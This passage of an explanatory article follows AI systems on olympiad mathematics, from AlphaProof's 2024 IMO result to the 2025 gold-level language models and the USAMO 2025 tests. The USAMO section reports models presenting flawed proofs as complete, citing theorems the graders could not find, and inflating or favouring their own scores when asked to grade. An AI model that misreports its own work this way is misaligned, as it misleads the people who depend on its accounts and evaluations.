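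Many of the translations were wrong, but this did limited harm because AlphaProof could also learn by disproving statements. Suppose a problem is to prove that the square of every non-zero integer is positive, and the translation leaves out "non-zero". The Lean statement is then false, because 0² isn't positive, but AlphaProof can learn from proving it false. It spent half of its attempts trying to disprove statements.

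A scheduling program selected which statements to try and set how long to spend on them. It gave the most weight to statements it classed as interesting, a tenth as much to undecided ones, a thousandth as much to those AlphaProof had fully proved, and none to those it had disproved. A statement's first search had a limit of 250 simulations, each a single pass down the tree. Every failure raised the limit by 17%, up to a maximum of 16,000 after 27 failures. The network then trained on the proofs and disproofs found, so that later searches began with better suggestions. The process ran for several weeks before the contest.

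### Training on a single problem

Jacek Krywko explains in *DeepMind's latest* (Ars Technica, November 2025) that AlphaProof did well on most competition problems after this training but still struggled with the hardest. For those, Google DeepMind added test-time reinforcement learning. AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the problem it is trying to solve, some simpler, some more general and some only loosely related. It then repeats the same cycle of search and training on these variants until it can prove the original. For a problem about an unknown function, a variant might give the function a convenient extra property or ask only for its value at 0.

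The result is a specialised copy of the network for each hard problem. In *AlphaProof and the IMO*, Greg Burnham compares the process to how people who are stuck try a slightly different problem to see whether it gives them any ideas.

The supplement to the *Nature* paper reports how often AlphaProof solved past IMO problems with different amounts of computing, measured in TPU-days. A TPU-day is one TPU, Google's own AI chip, running for a day.

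| Computing per problem | Test-time reinforcement learning | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | No | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | No | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days | Yes | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | Yes | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

The largest budget is equivalent to about 170 chips running for three days. The runs that trained on variants used at least a hundred times as much computing as the longest plain search, so it's impossible to tell from the table how much of the improvement came from that training. In algebra, going from 12 TPU-hours of search to 50 TPU-days of training on variants added 15 percentage points, while extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours added 8. In number theory, by contrast, the longer search added 23 points and training on variants added only 9. The table also doesn't resolve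 Polu's doubt, because every row uses the same kind of tree search.

Combinatorics hardly responded to either. With 360,000 times as much computing, AlphaProof's success rate there rose only from 11% to 20%.

### Four problems out of six

The IMO's organisers gave Google DeepMind the 2024 problems, and people translated them into formal language. AlphaProof attempted the five non-geometry problems.

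| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | Neither |
| 4 | Geometry | 10 | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | Neither |
| 6 | Algebra | 40 | AlphaProof |

AlphaGeometry 2 solved Problem 4 within 19 seconds of receiving the translated version, with a proof that added a single point to the figure. The other solutions took up to three days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and former IMO gold medallist, and Joseph Myers, a two-time IMO gold medallist who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, marked the four solutions under the IMO's rules and gave them all full marks. Lean had already checked AlphaProof's three proofs, so there was little room for disagreement, provided that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Gowers said that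 the program's ability to find a non-obvious construction was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

One point for partial progress on either remaining problem would have raised the AI score to the gold cutoff of 29. Thomas Hubert, who helped lead the project, later said that AlphaProof had seemed close to proving an intermediate result on Problem 3 that might have earned a point. According to Burnham, the Google DeepMind team let it run for an extra day, but it got no further.

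Problems 1, 2, 5 and 6 ask for an answer as well as a proof. People did not supply these answers to the system, although the published Lean version of Problem 6 already contains its answer, 2. A reader quoted the *Nature* paper's explanation in a discussion opened by Wieser (2025), *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model with access to Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers, including the right one for each of the four problems. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove the candidates. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent Lean user, said that if people had provided the answers he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds".

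### Problem 2 and a single good idea

Problem 2 asks for all pairs of positive integers *a* and *b* such that the greatest common divisor of *a*ⁿ + *b* and *b*ⁿ + *a* has the same value, *g*, for every large enough *n*. The pair (1, 1) works because both numbers are then always 2. The solver must prove that no other pair works.

The proof uses remainders on division by *K* = *ab* + 1, which has no factor in common with *a* or *b*. By Euler's theorem, there is therefore an exponent *m* for which *a*ᵐ and *b*ᵐ both leave remainder 1. If *n* is one less than a multiple of *m*, then *a*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as −*b*, since multiplying either by *a* gives remainder 1. So *K* divides *a*ⁿ + *b* and, in the same way, *b*ⁿ + *a*, and therefore divides *g*. When *n* is instead a large multiple of *m*, the two numbers leave the same remainders as 1 + *b* and 1 + *a*. So *ab* + 1 divides both *a*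 + 1 and *b* + 1, which is possible only if *a* = *b* = 1.

AlphaProof found the expression *ab* + 1, which was most of the problem, and its argument closely follows one of the official solutions. To test how far this was beyond general language models, Burnham gave the problem to OpenAI's o4-mini-high in 2025. The model failed in about a dozen attempts, but produced a valid proof in prose when Burnham gave it the hint to consider remainders on division by *ab* + 1.

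The Lean text of the proof is bizarre. Floris van Doorn, another Lean user, noticed that it opens with induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2, and contains the whole substance of the argument in the base case. Lean accepts harmless detours like this, and Google DeepMind's training rewarded correct proofs, however ugly. Human Lean experts wrote the explanatory comments in the published versions.

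### Problem 6: a proof for people

Problem 6, which Chen (2024), in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, gives in full, concerns functions *f* that turn each rational number into a rational number. Such a function is "aquaesulian" (from the Roman name for Bath, the host city) if, for every *x* and *y*, at least one of these equations holds:

*f*(*x* + *f*(*y*)) = *f*(*x*) + *y* or *f*(*f*(*x*) + *y*) = *x* + *f*(*y*).

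Different pairs can satisfy different equations, which makes the condition hard to use. The problem is to show that there is a number *c* such that, for every aquaesulian function, *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) takes at most *c* different values as *r* varies, and to find the smallest such *c*.

The limit can't be 1. Let *f*(*x*) = 2⌊*x*⌋ − *x*, where ⌊*x*⌋ is the largest integer no greater than *x*. This function is aquaesulian, and *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) is 0 when *r* is an integer and −2 when it isn't.

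To show that there are never more than two values, a person would start by proving general facts about *f*. Burnham sketches the first half of such a solution, which corresponds to steps 1 to 4 here.

1. Put *y* = *x*. Both equations now say that *f*(*x* + *f*(*x*)) = *x* + *f*(*x*), so this is true for every *x*.
2. Suppose *f*(*a*) = *f*(*b*), and put *x* = *a* and *y* = *b*. With the help of step 1, either equation gives *a* = *b*. So *f* never takes the same value twice.
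3. Put *x* = *y* = 0. Then *f*(*f*(0)) = *f*(0), so *f*(0) = 0 by step 2.
4. Put *y* = −*f*(*x*). Either equation leads to *f*(−*f*(*x*)) = −*x*. Every rational number is therefore a value of *f*, which means that *f* has an inverse, *g*, that undoes it. It also follows that *f*(−*x*) = −*g*(*x*) and *g*(−*x*) = −*f*(*x*).
5. So *f*(*r*) + *f*(−*r*) = *f*(*r*) − *g*(*r*). Call this difference *d*(*r*). Rewritten with *g*, the original condition says that *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) always equals either *f*(*x* + *y*) or *g*(*x* + *y*).
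6. Suppose *d*(*x*) and *d*(*y*) are different. Then *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) and *f*(*y*) + *g*(*x*) are also different, so one of them is *f*(*x* + *y*) and the other is *g*(*x* + *y*). Swap the names *x* and *y* if necessary, so that *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*).
7. Apply step 5 to the numbers *x* + *y* and −*y*, which add up to *x*. It says that *f*(*x* + *y*) + *g*(−*y*) is either *f*(*x*) or *g*(*x*). But this sum equals *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*) − *f*(*y*), which is *f*(*x*) − *d*(*y*). So *d*(*y*) is either 0 or equal to *d*(*x*), and step 6 assumed that it isn't equal to *d*(*x*).

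So if *d* takes two different values, one of them is 0. It therefore has at most two values, and the answer is 2. The steps are short, but they build on each other, and a contestant who doesn't think to use the inverse can spend hours on equations that don't help. Only five contestants earned full marks.

### Problem 6: AlphaProof's route

As far as Burnham could tell, AlphaProof's proof that there are at most two values establishes nothing general about *f*. It applies the original condition to one particular combination of numbers after another. Each application leaves two possibilities, so ten of them could in principle produce 1,024 cases, and the proof has to follow every branch to the conclusion or a contradiction. Burnham called this about as "low" a road as a solution could take. He noted in his article for Epoch AI that none of the seven solutions to Problem 6 in the IMO's guide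 for markers looks like AlphaProof's. He suspects that most mathematicians would see this kind of grinding as a dead end for interesting problems.

But almost all of the world's best young problem-solvers had failed on Problem 6, so dismissing the solution seems odd, and Burnham admits he is suspicious of his own reaction. Still, the low human success rate exaggerates the difficulty for a machine. Contestants know that the last problem is usually the hardest, and many may have sensibly spent their time on Problems 4 and 5. Those who tried Problem 6 had to build a long chain of results before time ran out, while AlphaProof had up to three days and used Lean to keep track of the cases.

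Burnham's description also leaves out the difficulty of choosing which numbers to substitute. There are infinitely many, and poor choices multiply the cases without ever closing them. The description also covers only half of the problem. The Lean statement says that 2 is the smallest limit, so AlphaProof also had to show that some aquaesulian function gives two different values, and splitting into cases can't produce such a function. Burnham says that finding one isn't trivial.

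Problem 6 is therefore good evidence that AlphaProof could find long, correct arguments in an enormous space of possibilities, but much weaker evidence that it could come up with a helpful new concept, as a person does in step 4 by introducing the inverse.

### The snail and the counting sequence

Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics. In Problem 5, a snail called Turbo must cross a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column contains more than one. Meeting a monster sends Turbo back to the start. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that is always enough.

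The answer is only 3. Turbo uses the first attempt to find the monster in the second row. If that monster isn't at the edge of the board, Turbo can go around it on the left or the right, and the third row's single monster can't block both ways. Once past, Turbo moves back into the column below the first monster, which can't contain another, and goes straight down. A monster at the edge requires a different plan. The problem needs almost no mathematical knowledge, but there's no standard technique to start from.

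It is also awkward to express in Lean. One has to define a strategy as a function that takes the record of earlier attempts and known monsters and returns the next path, then state that it succeeds wherever the monsters are. Burnham reports that Google DeepMind's experts needed more than a day to write this down. He also wondered whether the right answer had been missing from the list of candidates. The *Nature* paper shows that it was on the list, but AlphaProof did not find a proof.

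Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive integers, and each later number is the count of times the previous number has appeared so far. Contestants had to prove that the numbers in the odd positions, or those in the even positions, eventually repeat in a cycle. Eight contestants earned full marks. Burnham notes that every solution he had seen required inventing some way to organise the information, usually a diagram, and argues that neither this problem nor Problem 5 could be solved by routine, laborious work.

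Working in Lean may also have made the problems harder. Myers later wrote complete Lean solutions to Problems 3 and 5. His solution to Problem 5, finished in November 2024, was longer than any other IMO solution in the two main Lean collections, and his solution to Problem 3 was longer still. Even with the right idea, AlphaProof would have needed an unusually long proof. These two explanations are hard to separate, but AlphaProof's weakness in combinatorics extended well beyond the 2024 problems, since it could solve only a fifth of past combinatorics problems with its largest compute budget.

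The choice of problems therefore had a large effect on the score. At the success rates for that budget, AlphaProof would solve about 2.6 problems on average in an exam with two algebra problems, one number theory problem and two combinatorics problems, and it solved three. Epoch AI found that only three of the previous ten IMOs had two combinatorics problems as hard as these. With a more typical mix of problems, the same system might well have reached gold.

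### Three days, and a translator

Within minutes of the announcement, Buzzard questioned whether anyone could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. Contestants would also have solved far more with that much time. In his Epoch AI article, Burnham says he thinks this hardly matters, because the interesting question is whether a system can solve the problems at all, and engineers can usually make it faster later.

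A medal measures performance under a time limit, and AlphaProof didn't match a silver medallist by that standard. The result does show that a machine could produce the proofs if any method was allowed. AlphaProof used the extra time to train on variants of the problem, as well as to make up for slow software. With two TPU-minutes per problem, it solved fewer than half of the past IMO problems in algebra. It could also make any number of failed attempts because Lean checked each proof, whereas contestants have nobody to tell them whether a proof is right.

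The hand translation is a smaller concern for the problems AlphaProof solved, because their Lean versions stay close to the original wording. Myers observed that Google DeepMind's practice was to put everything into a single theorem statement instead of introducing extra definitions, which leaves translators little room to slip in a helpful idea. Burnham considers translation a weak spot, but a separate task that others can improve. Relying on hand translation does mean that the system couldn't take the exam by itself, even though Google DeepMind had a model that had produced 80 million translations. A wrong translation is harmless in training, where any precise statement will do, but in the contest it would mean solving the wrong problem.

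Nature Asia says that the researchers acknowledge AlphaProof's limitations on other kinds of difficult problem. By July 2024 Google DeepMind had also tried the 2024 problems on an experimental system, built on Gemini, that read and reasoned in ordinary language without using Lean. The company said that the results "showed great promise" but gave no score.

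## Two language models reach gold in July 2025

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that one of its language models, working in ordinary prose, had solved Problems 1 to 5 of that year's IMO. Both models failed on Problem 6 and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the gold cutoff. According to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), 26 of the 630 contestants scored higher. Since 72 contestants won gold, the other 46 must have tied with the models.

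Each model received the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in natural language. Neither model used Lean or a geometry engine, and nobody translated the problems into a formal language.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An unnamed experimental reasoning model | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think |
| Announcement | Saturday 19 July | Monday 21 July |
| Time | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the contest's 4.5-hour limit |
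| Tools and internet | None | None |
| Markers | Three former IMO medallists | IMO coordinators |
| Problem 6 | The model gave no answer | Not solved |
| Published | Unedited proofs of Problems 1 to 5 | Typeset proofs of Problems 1 to 5 |

### The conditions and the proofs

Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's project, described the test conditions in an announcement, most of which Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025) reproduces. Three former medallists marked each proof independently, and a score became final only when all three agreed. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Wei said that OpenAI had hired them from outside the company. The team gave the model the problems at about one in the morning, soon after the contestants had finished and the organisers had posted the paper,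 so it had no chance to learn from published solutions.

Google's announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the score and said that graders found the solutions "clear, precise and most of them easy to follow". It also notes that the IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct but did not examine the system that produced them. Willison (2025) states, in a blog post with the same title, that Gemini had no tools or internet access.

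Wei described the style of OpenAI's proofs as "a little atrocious", and some are five to ten pages long. Noam Brown, another member of the team, said that ChatGPT could have rewritten them to be more readable, but that the team preferred to post the originals for transparency.

In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a reader who had gone through both companies' answers to Problems 1, 4 and 5 expected all six answers to earn full marks. OpenAI's proof for Problem 4 was roundabout but reached the result. For Problem 1, OpenAI's model used the approach the reader thought most people would take, while Google's Gemini used a less obvious one that also dealt with a messy case. The reader was impressed enough to wonder whether Gemini's training data had included an equivalent problem, though there is no other evidence that it did.

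The OpenAI team used a great deal of computing on Problem 6, and the model returned "No answer". A contestant would have written something down in the hope of partial credit. Wei and his colleagues were still pleased, because language models had been notorious for producing convincing proofs that hid an error such as a reversed inequality. Brown told Sequoia Capital about a Stanford mathematician who has sent him the same unsolved problem after each new reasoning model came out. Every earlier model returned a wrong solution, but this one reported that it could not solve the problem. This evidence is encouraging but consists of one contest problem and one anecdote. OpenAI has published no figures on how often the model gives a wrong proof rather than no answer.

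### OpenAI: rewarding proofs without an answer key

The core team was Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu. Their ideas started to come together about six months before the interview, and the final push for the contest took about two months, with help from the people who ran OpenAI's training and computing systems.

They started from the fact that reinforcement learning relied on problems with short answers. Brown gave the example of the AIME, an American contest for school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Training on answers alone can reward a guess. For example, a model could find (1, 1), the answer to Problem 2 of the 2024 IMO, by trying a few small numbers, and get full credit without a proof.

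OpenAI's researchers say they found a way to make reinforcement learning work on "hard-to-verify" tasks such as proofs, but they haven't described it. Hsu told Scientific American that the project had involved "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers", so the training must have included some way to score a whole argument. An obvious candidate is a second language model that reads and marks the proof. Commentators drawing on later press reports described such a system, a "universal verifier" that checks another model's work, but OpenAI has not confirmed how it worked or whether this model's training used it.

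The team also let the model work for much longer. Brown said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, thought for seconds, the company's Deep Research tool for minutes, and the new model for hours. Hsu described an internal test that took a long time to run because of the extra thinking. Wei marked the results by hand, and they were good enough to make gold seem possible. Brown pointed out that longer thinking also slows down research, since a model that thinks for a month needs a month for each test.

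Finally, the system ran many computations in parallel. Brown told Sequoia Capital that this had "a multi-agent component", meaning that several copies of a model worked on a problem together in some way, and said that the team probably couldn't discuss the exact techniques. OpenAI's account leaves out how many copies there were, what they exchanged and how the system arrived at a single proof, as well as the model's size, its training data and the cost of the run.

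### Google: parallel thinking, worked solutions and hints

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before it answers, instead of following a single line of thought. Luong and Lockhart say that for the contest, Google also trained the model with new reinforcement learning techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. They add that Google gave Gemini access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and included some general hints on how to approach IMO problems in its instructions.

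This list is more specific than OpenAI's, but each item on it is vague on an important point. "Access" to a collection of solutions might mean that Gemini trained on them, or that it could consult them while answering, which would be closer to letting a contestant bring a book. Brown wrote on X that OpenAI's model had not retrieved any documents during its attempt. Google's announcement includes no such statement about Gemini, and it doesn't include the hints. General advice, such as trying small cases first, would be harmless because every trained contestant has heard it, but advice that happened to fit one of the six problems would not be. OpenAI hasn't published its prompts either.

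*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (November 2025) presents IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level tests vetted by a panel of specialists, and credits them with "a crucial role" in Google's gold-medal score. One part checks short answers and another checks proofs. Google's model scored 80.0% on the answers and 65.7% on the harder set of proofs. The best models from other companies were 6.9 percentage points behind on answers and 42.4 points behind on those proofs, so they could often find the right answer but could seldom justify it. Google built the tests and used them to guide its own model's development, which probably widened the gap. Even so, a gap that large suggests that the new ability was in writing proofs more than in finding answers.

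The paper also reports that marking programs built on Gemini agreed well with human markers. Such a program could supply the missing score for reinforcement learning on proofs, but Google didn't say in its announcement whether it used one for this.

### How much of this was for the contest?

OpenAI said that its model was a general-purpose one. Brown contrasted it with the AI systems for poker and the board game Diplomacy that he and Wei had worked on, which had each taken years to master a single game. Jerry Tworek, another OpenAI researcher, said that the model had received "very little IMO-specific work". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), Tworek added that the same reinforcement learning system was behind ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI's entry in a programming contest that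 week, which narrowly lost to a human.

OpenAI did some work specific to the IMO, even if it was "very little." Wei belonged to a group called MathGen, the final sprint was aimed at the IMO, and Brown acknowledged on X that the company had spent months collecting and curating high-quality mathematical data for training. Nobody outside OpenAI could test the model on anything else, so outsiders had only the company's word that it was general.

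Google clearly did more to prepare its model for the olympiad. It used solutions and hints, as well as data and evaluations from about fifty experts whom Luong and Lockhart thank. But the model was still a version of a general-purpose one, and it received far less special preparation than AlphaGeometry or the human contestants, whose coaches also give them many hints.

Google's model may look more specialised than OpenAI's partly because Google listed its special measures, while OpenAI described its methods only in general terms. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that both companies could reach gold with a general language model and some extra mathematical training, without needing a formal language.

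### An hour after the medals

OpenAI announced its result at about 6 p.m. in Queensland, where the contest took place, shortly after the closing ceremony. In *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the contest's volunteer graders complained that the students deserved the limelight "for much longer than one hour". The grader wrote that other companies then hurried to publish, and that newspapers covered the AI systems when they might have covered the contestants.

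Google waited until Monday, 21 July, to announce its result. Its chief executive for AI, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO's board had originally asked all AI companies to hold back until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Harmonic, a start-up that had also attempted the problems, said the board had asked companies to wait until 28 July. According to Hassabis, Google had permission to announce earlier.

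Brown replied that OpenAI had consulted a member of the IMO's board, had waited until after the award ceremony as the member asked, and had received no request for a longer delay. The two accounts are compatible, because companies that had made arrangements with the organisers knew of a later date, while OpenAI was not part of those arrangements and had heard only the shorter request. On this evidence OpenAI broke no promise, though it could have found out what the organisers preferred if it had wanted to know.

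Why OpenAI had stayed outside is also disputed. Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to take part in a version of the contest in Lean. The company declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and nobody offered it a prose version. But on 28 June, more than two weeks before the contest, Joseph Myers had written in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive that developers who wanted a proper assessment of prose proofs should already have been talking to the organisers. OpenAI seems to have waited for an invitation, while other companies had to ask to take part.

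### What official marking added

Because OpenAI had paid its own markers, many people treated Google's score as official and OpenAI's as only a claim. Some graders of the students' scripts thought neither description was quite right. *IMO 2025*, written by one of them, calls any talk of "officially graded" AI solutions a misrepresentation "at best", since asking a few individual coordinators for an opinion isn't the same as going through the contest's full marking procedure.

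*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes some informal marking at the closing party, where representatives of AI companies went round with laptops and asked coordinators to assess scripts on the spot. The coordinator does not name the companies. Normally, coordinators follow a confidential marking scheme and discuss scripts with one another to keep marks consistent. The coordinator also wrote that no formal agreement or rules governed the participation of AI. Luong and Lockhart say that coordinators marked Gemini's solutions by the same criteria as the students' and certified the result.

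There is little reason to doubt that each model solved five problems. The elaborate grading procedure exists mainly to settle partial credit, such as whether an unfinished idea is worth 1 point or 2, or whether a proof with a gap should lose a point. Almost any competent grader would give a complete proof 7 points, and both companies have published their proofs.

Both models scored exactly the gold cutoff, so losing a single point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. OpenAI's markers didn't have the confidential marking schemes, and its proofs were harder to read than the other model's. A strict coordinator might have deducted a point even if every main argument was sound. That would have changed the medal but hardly anything else about the result.

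### Terence Tao's warning

The most careful objection came from Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had won an IMO gold medal as a child. Tao wrote on Mastodon, shortly after the contest, that it is a mistake to think of a task as simply within or beyond the reach of AI. Success depends on the resources and help a system gets, and on how its makers report the result. To illustrate this, he imagined changing the rules for a human team at the IMO:

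- The students get several days for each problem, or the team leader puts them in a costly time machine in which months pass during a 4.5-hour paper.
- The leader rewrites the problems in a more convenient form.
- The students may use calculators, algebra software, proof assistants, textbooks or the internet.
- All six work on the same problem together and share their dead ends.
- The leader nudges them towards promising approaches.
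- All six write solutions, and the leader hands in only the best.
- If no solution is good enough, the team quietly withdraws, and nobody learns that it took part.

Tao thought a team that might miss bronze under the normal rules could reliably win gold under some of these, even though students would still have written every proof. So he warned against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" between AI systems, or between AI systems and people. He also declined to comment on any company's own results unless it had disclosed its method beforehand, and stressed that he wasn't singling out any company.

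The 2024 silver-medal score depended on the first three changes Tao listed: extra days, hand translations and Lean. The 2025 models used neither translations nor tools, and they met the time limit in wall-clock time. That is an advance by Tao's criteria, though the other changes he listed are harder to rule out.

In 4.5 hours, a thousand copies of a model running in parallel can do 4,500 hours of work, while a person can do only 4.5. OpenAI and Google both used parallel computation, and neither has said how much. Dolinar said in a statement, quoted in The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025), that the IMO "cannot validate the methods", including the computing used and any human involvement, or confirm that anyone could reproduce the results. This applied to Google's entry as well as OpenAI's.

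In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, the mathematician Emily Riehl wrote that models often generate many answers, grade them and submit the strongest, and that students would do better too if several of them could work separately and hand in the best script. This is a fair objection to comparing the models with contestants. Whether it also counts against the models' ability depends on who does the choosing. If the system, rather than a person, picks out the one correct proof from a hundred attempts, it has shown that it can tell good proofs from bad, which is much of what a mathematician needs.

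OpenAI's statements don't quite settle how it arrived at one proof per problem. Tworek said that the model had no special evaluation framework around it, but Brown spoke of several agents working in parallel, so their work must have been combined or narrowed down somehow. Wei watched the model's progress as it ran and checked the finished proofs by hand before the markers saw them, but nothing suggests that he chose between different versions. Google says only that Deep Think can combine several solutions before giving its final answer, which implies that the system made any selection itself.

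Picking the best of many attempts can't by itself explain the gold-medal scores. The Decoder reports that MathArena, a website that tests language models on new competition problems, gave the 2025 olympiad problems to several publicly available models and used a procedure that picked the best of 32 attempts. The highest score was 13 points.

Tao's last change, the silent withdrawal, matters less for these two results than for judging how AI models did overall. A company whose model had done badly could say nothing. The coordinator who described the closing party raised the same worry, noting that the IMO publishes the marks of students who score zero. Free Malaysia Today's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) quotes the IMO as saying that companies had "privately tested" their models on the problems, without giving a number. Two gold-medal scores therefore don't show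 how often such systems would have failed, and neither company has said how its model would do if it took the same paper again.

Favourable conditions don't make the proofs less correct. Most teenagers would still score close to zero with a week per problem, five friends and a list of hints, so such conditions can't by themselves produce five complete solutions. But they can easily make the difference between a system that matches a gold medallist and one that needs a lot of hardware to do so. The 2025 results show that two language models could find and write out these proofs within a contest day, though nobody outside the companies knows how much it cost.

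### What later emerged about the models

OpenAI never publicly released the version of its model used in the contest. Hsu told Scientific American that GPT-5, released in August 2025, didn't include the new techniques. Tworek first suggested that a release might be possible by the end of the year. In The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, he said that an improved version would come out in the following months. When the AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether it would be a specialized model, Tworek answered that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model, and that this one would fix some limitations of language models but obviously not all.

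Programming contests provided some evidence for the claim of generality. The XAGI Labs newsletter item *OpenAI's IMO Gold model also wins IOI Gold* says that the same model reached a gold-medal score at the International Olympiad in Informatics, the equivalent contest for school programmers, and would have placed sixth among the human entrants. In September 2025, OpenAI attempted the problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest with GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the two models solved all 12 problems, 11 of them at the first attempt, without training specifically for the contest. The best human team solved 11. The researcher didn't say whether the experimental model was the IMO model.

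These results make it less likely that OpenAI had built a system only for olympiad mathematics. They are weaker support for its claim about hard-to-verify tasks, because programming contests automatically check each submission against test cases.

Google said in July 2025 that it would give a version of its model to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and later to subscribers of its most expensive plan. It later built a research system, Aletheia, on an advanced version of Deep Think. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) and *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) both describe Aletheia as a cycle in which one component writes a proof, another looks for errors and a third revises it. It is still unknown whether the model that took the 2025 olympiad had anything similar behind its "parallel thinking".

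## Language models on olympiad proofs in 2025, with and without a checking loop

Outsiders couldn't rerun the two models that scored 35 at the 2025 IMO, but they could test publicly available language models. In the first such test on new olympiad proof problems, in March 2025, the models scored 5% or less. Within weeks of the July contest, two researchers claimed that one public model could solve the same five problems as the gold-scoring models, without extra training, if it repeatedly checked and corrected its own proofs.

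### The American olympiad of March 2025

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) has the same format as the IMO and is about as difficult. The MathArena team gave the 2025 problems to several language models within hours of their release, before any model could have trained on the solutions. Each model made four attempts at each problem and was told to include every step of the proof (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, *Proof or Bluff*, 2025). All four graders had been on a national IMO team or reached the last stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them independently marked each answer without knowing which model had produced it.

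The team added five more models later, when it could no longer fully hide from the graders which model they were marking. The scores are averages over the four attempts.

| Model | Marked | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Total, of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, original version | First | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | First | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | First | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
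| QwQ | First | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | First | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | First | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Grok 3 | Later | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| o4-mini | Later | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| o3 | Later | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Later | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | Later | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |

None of the first six models averaged more than 2 points, although the best models of the time matched top human contestants on the AIME, where only the answer counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored about 25%. According to Petrov and colleagues, it was the only one of the four best models released before the problems were public, so the other three could have seen solutions in training. Any such exposure probably didn't help them much, because they scored almost nothing outside Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest.

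### Right answers and wrong proofs

Problem 5 shows why a model could be good at answers and bad at proofs. It asks for every positive integer *k* such that

(C(*n*, 0)ᵏ + C(*n*, 1)ᵏ + ... + C(*n*, *n*)ᵏ) ÷ (*n* + 1)

is an integer for every positive integer *n*. Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1) ÷ 3, which is an integer only if *k* is even, so no odd *k* works. When *k* = 2, the first four values of *n* give 1, 2, 5 and 14, all integers. It is natural to guess that every even *k* works, and the guess is correct. A test that checked only answers would award full marks at this point, but the real work is proving the guess for every even *k* and every *n*. No model averaged more than 0.3 points out of 7 on this problem.

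The graders often saw models generalize from a pattern in a few small cases. On Problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition but gave only 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame this on training that rewards a single answer in a marked box.

Other errors were less closely tied to that kind of training. On Problem 2, Claude 3.7 proved a statement for one index and then used it for every index. On Problem 3, a game between two players, most models argued that the wrong player wins. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the graders couldn't find. o3-mini dismissed essential steps as "trivial". The models rarely made algebra mistakes, and every correct solution to the geometry problem relied on long calculations.

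Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models presented almost every answer as a complete solution. The exceptions were two attempts at Problem 2 in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous proof.

The models were also poor at marking. Petrov and colleagues gave three of them the marking scheme and a correct solution for each problem and asked them to grade all the answers. o3-mini gave its own answers an average total of 19.5 points, compared with 0.9 from the human graders. o4-mini's marks were closer to the human ones overall, but it favoured answers from OpenAI's models and gave its own nearly double the human graders' score. A model that can't recognise a bad proof even when given a correct solution seems unlikely to check its own work well.

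### Deep Think doubles the score

Google announced Gemini's Deep Think mode in May 2025. Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think* (2025) gives its USAMO score as 49.4%, or about 21 points, twice what MathArena's graders had given Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Google had also updated Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier that month, so the new mode may not account for the whole increase. Google's *Gemini 2.5* announcement calls the score "impressive" but doesn't describe how the company marked the proofs.

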